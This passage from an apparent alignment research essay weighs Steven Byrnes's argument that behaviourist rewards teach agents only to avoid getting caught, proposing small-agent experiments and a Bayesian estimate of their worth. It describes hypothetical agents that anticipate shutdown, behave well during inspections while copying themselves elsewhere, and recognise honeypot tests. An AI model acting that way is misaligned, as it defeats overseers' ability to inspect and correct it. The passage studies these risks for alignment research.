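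The probe has an unfair advantage because it also penalises spills in levels without cameras, so the comparison needs a fourth group that gets a penalty from the simulator for every spill. This reward is still behaviourist, since it depends only on what happens in the world. If the fourth group does as well as the group with the probe, the benefit came from catching every spill, not from reading the agent's thoughts. Byrnes could reply that no such simulator exists outside the laboratory. The agents might also learn to represent spills in a form that the probe misses, so the experimenters should check with a second probe that never affects the reward.

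The experiment draws on Byrnes's distinction, and people discussing his posts have already suggested toy models of non-behaviourist rewards. The equal routes and the four groups are new here. A good result for this probe would not show that non-behaviourist rewards help alignment in general. Byrnes thinks that one such reward, curiosity, makes alignment harder.

### Why Byrnes doubts that more tests will help

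Byrnes thinks we already know how such tests would turn out. In his view, every agent built on reinforcement learning and search is already ruthless, and researchers have had such agents to study for decades without solving the problem. He compares testing them for bad intentions to using a gadget to check whether a bear that is chasing you wants to hurt you. He thinks tests are worth developing, but a test can't show anyone how to build an agent that would pass it.

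Byrnes's deeper objection is about the cycle of training, inspecting and fixing, which he describes in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. When the *Coast Runners* boat drives in circles, for instance, programmers can switch it off, add a reward for passing waypoints on the course, and train it again. This works well today, and he expects it to keep working for some time.

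Inspecting an agent and fixing its bad behavior stops working once the agent can plan around its programmers. An agent that thinks they may switch it off can prepare for that, just as someone who thinks the cafeteria may be closed packs a lunch. It could behave well during inspections, so that the programmers find nothing to fix, while copying itself elsewhere. Byrnes expects a fairly sharp change, with demonstrations and profits improving until agents become capable enough to do this.

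Honeypots, or staged temptations, have the same problem. Byrnes imagines a prisoner whom the guards have caught and punished several times for trying to escape. If a riot leaves the prison unguarded, he will still escape, because the punishments taught him which attempts fail without making him want to stay. Similarly, a capable agent could spare the water jug in every test because it had learned to recognise tests. Byrnes recommends honeypots as a check, but not as the main plan for alignment.

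*We need a field of Reward Function Design* calls for more work on the reward function itself. It criticizes researchers who connect neuroscience with AI for studying almost everything about reinforcement learning in the brain except what the reward function contains. It also argues that trying thousands of reward functions in simulation would not help if all of them lead to callous agents.

### What small agents can still contribute

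The train-inspect-fix argument applies most directly to someone who uses tests to approve one agent. Researchers can also use experiments to look for general relations between training and goals. Brown and Young's similarity table, for example, predicts before an agent is trained what it will come to value. If such relations held across algorithms and network sizes, developers could use them to choose how to train a capable agent before it had any plans it could hide. That is a long way off, since the table covers only one algorithm, one network design and a few coloured shapes.

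Experiments on small agents could also produce evidence against Byrnes's theory. If agents penalised by camera spared the jug even when half the levels had no cameras, and this held for several algorithms, the result would contradict a definite prediction of his claim that behaviourist rewards teach agents only to avoid getting caught. Byrnes could fairly answer that the agents were too weak for his argument to apply. But he also cites the boat and the tic-tac-toe program as evidence, and neither was any closer to AGI, so contrary results from small agents should count against his theory.

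Even if Byrnes is right about the problem, proposed solutions will need testing. In episode 39 of the AXRP podcast (2024), Hubinger describes deliberately building AI systems with particular failures so that researchers can test whether their remedies work. If Byrnes or anyone else finds a promising reward function for social instincts, the water jug experiment would be an easy first test. Researchers could use it to reject a bad proposal early, though passing it would give little assurance that the proposal would work in an AGI.

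None of these replies removes the danger of an agent that understands it is being tested. Experiments on small agents can't provide evidence about this danger, because those agents don't understand that they are being tested.

### How much a result should change our minds

A simple calculation shows how the weakness of a stand-in reduces the value of an experiment. The probabilities are invented for illustration. Suppose that Byrnes's view gives a certain result a probability of 0.8, and the sceptic's view gives it 0.3. If the experiment used real brain-like AGI and the result occurred, the likelihood ratio would be

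0.8 / 0.3 ≈ 2.7.

Someone who had thought the two views equally likely should now give Byrnes's view a probability of 73%.

With small agents, the result may have nothing to do with AGI. Suppose that the probability that it carries over is only 0.3, and that otherwise both views give it a probability of 0.5. The probabilities of the result become

Byrnes's view: 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.59

sceptic's view: 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.44

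and the ratio falls to 0.59 / 0.44, or about 1.3. The same person should now move only from 50% to 57%. If the experiment came out the other way, the ratio would be 0.41 / 0.56, or about 0.73, and they should move to 42%.

These are small changes, and repeating the experiment might not enlarge them much. Five independent results in Byrnes's favour would multiply to a ratio of about 4.3. But five experiments on similar small agents could all mislead for the same reason, perhaps because none of the agents plans very far. Suppose that either all five results carry over or none do, and that in the second case they would all come out the same way, with a probability of 0.5 for each direction. Five results in Byrnes's favour then have a combined ratio of

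(0.3 × 0.8⁵ + 0.7 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.3⁵ + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 1.3,

which is no better than one.

A better stand-in for brain-like AGI would help more. If the probability that a result carries over to AGI rose from 0.3 to 0.6, one result would have a likelihood ratio of 0.68 / 0.38, or about 1.8, as much as two independent results from the weaker agents. Researchers could try to raise this probability by using agents that plan with a learned model and keep learning during the test. They could also repeat an experiment with networks of several sizes. If the preference for the bed by the window grew steadily weaker as the networks grew, it would be a mistake to expect the same preference in an AGI. If the preference stayed the same across a thousandfold increase in size, the estimate of 0.3 would seem too low.
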